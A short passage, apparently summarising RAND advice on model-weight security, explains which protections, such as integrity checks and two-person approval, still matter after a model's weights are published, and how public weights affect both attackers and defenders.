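RAND points out that keeping particular copies of a model secret has no value once the developer has published it. Caps on outgoing data and isolated storage then no longer serve their main purpose. RAND advises developers to consider before release whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

A company that runs a public model still has to protect its users' prompts and prevent changes to its own copy. Comparing that copy with a reference copy, requiring approval by two people and using unshared machines are as useful for a public model as for a secret one. Attackers can prepare more easily against a public model, because they can download it and search for bits to flip without breaking in anywhere.

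Public weights also help defenders, because operators and customers can compare what a service runs with the published original.
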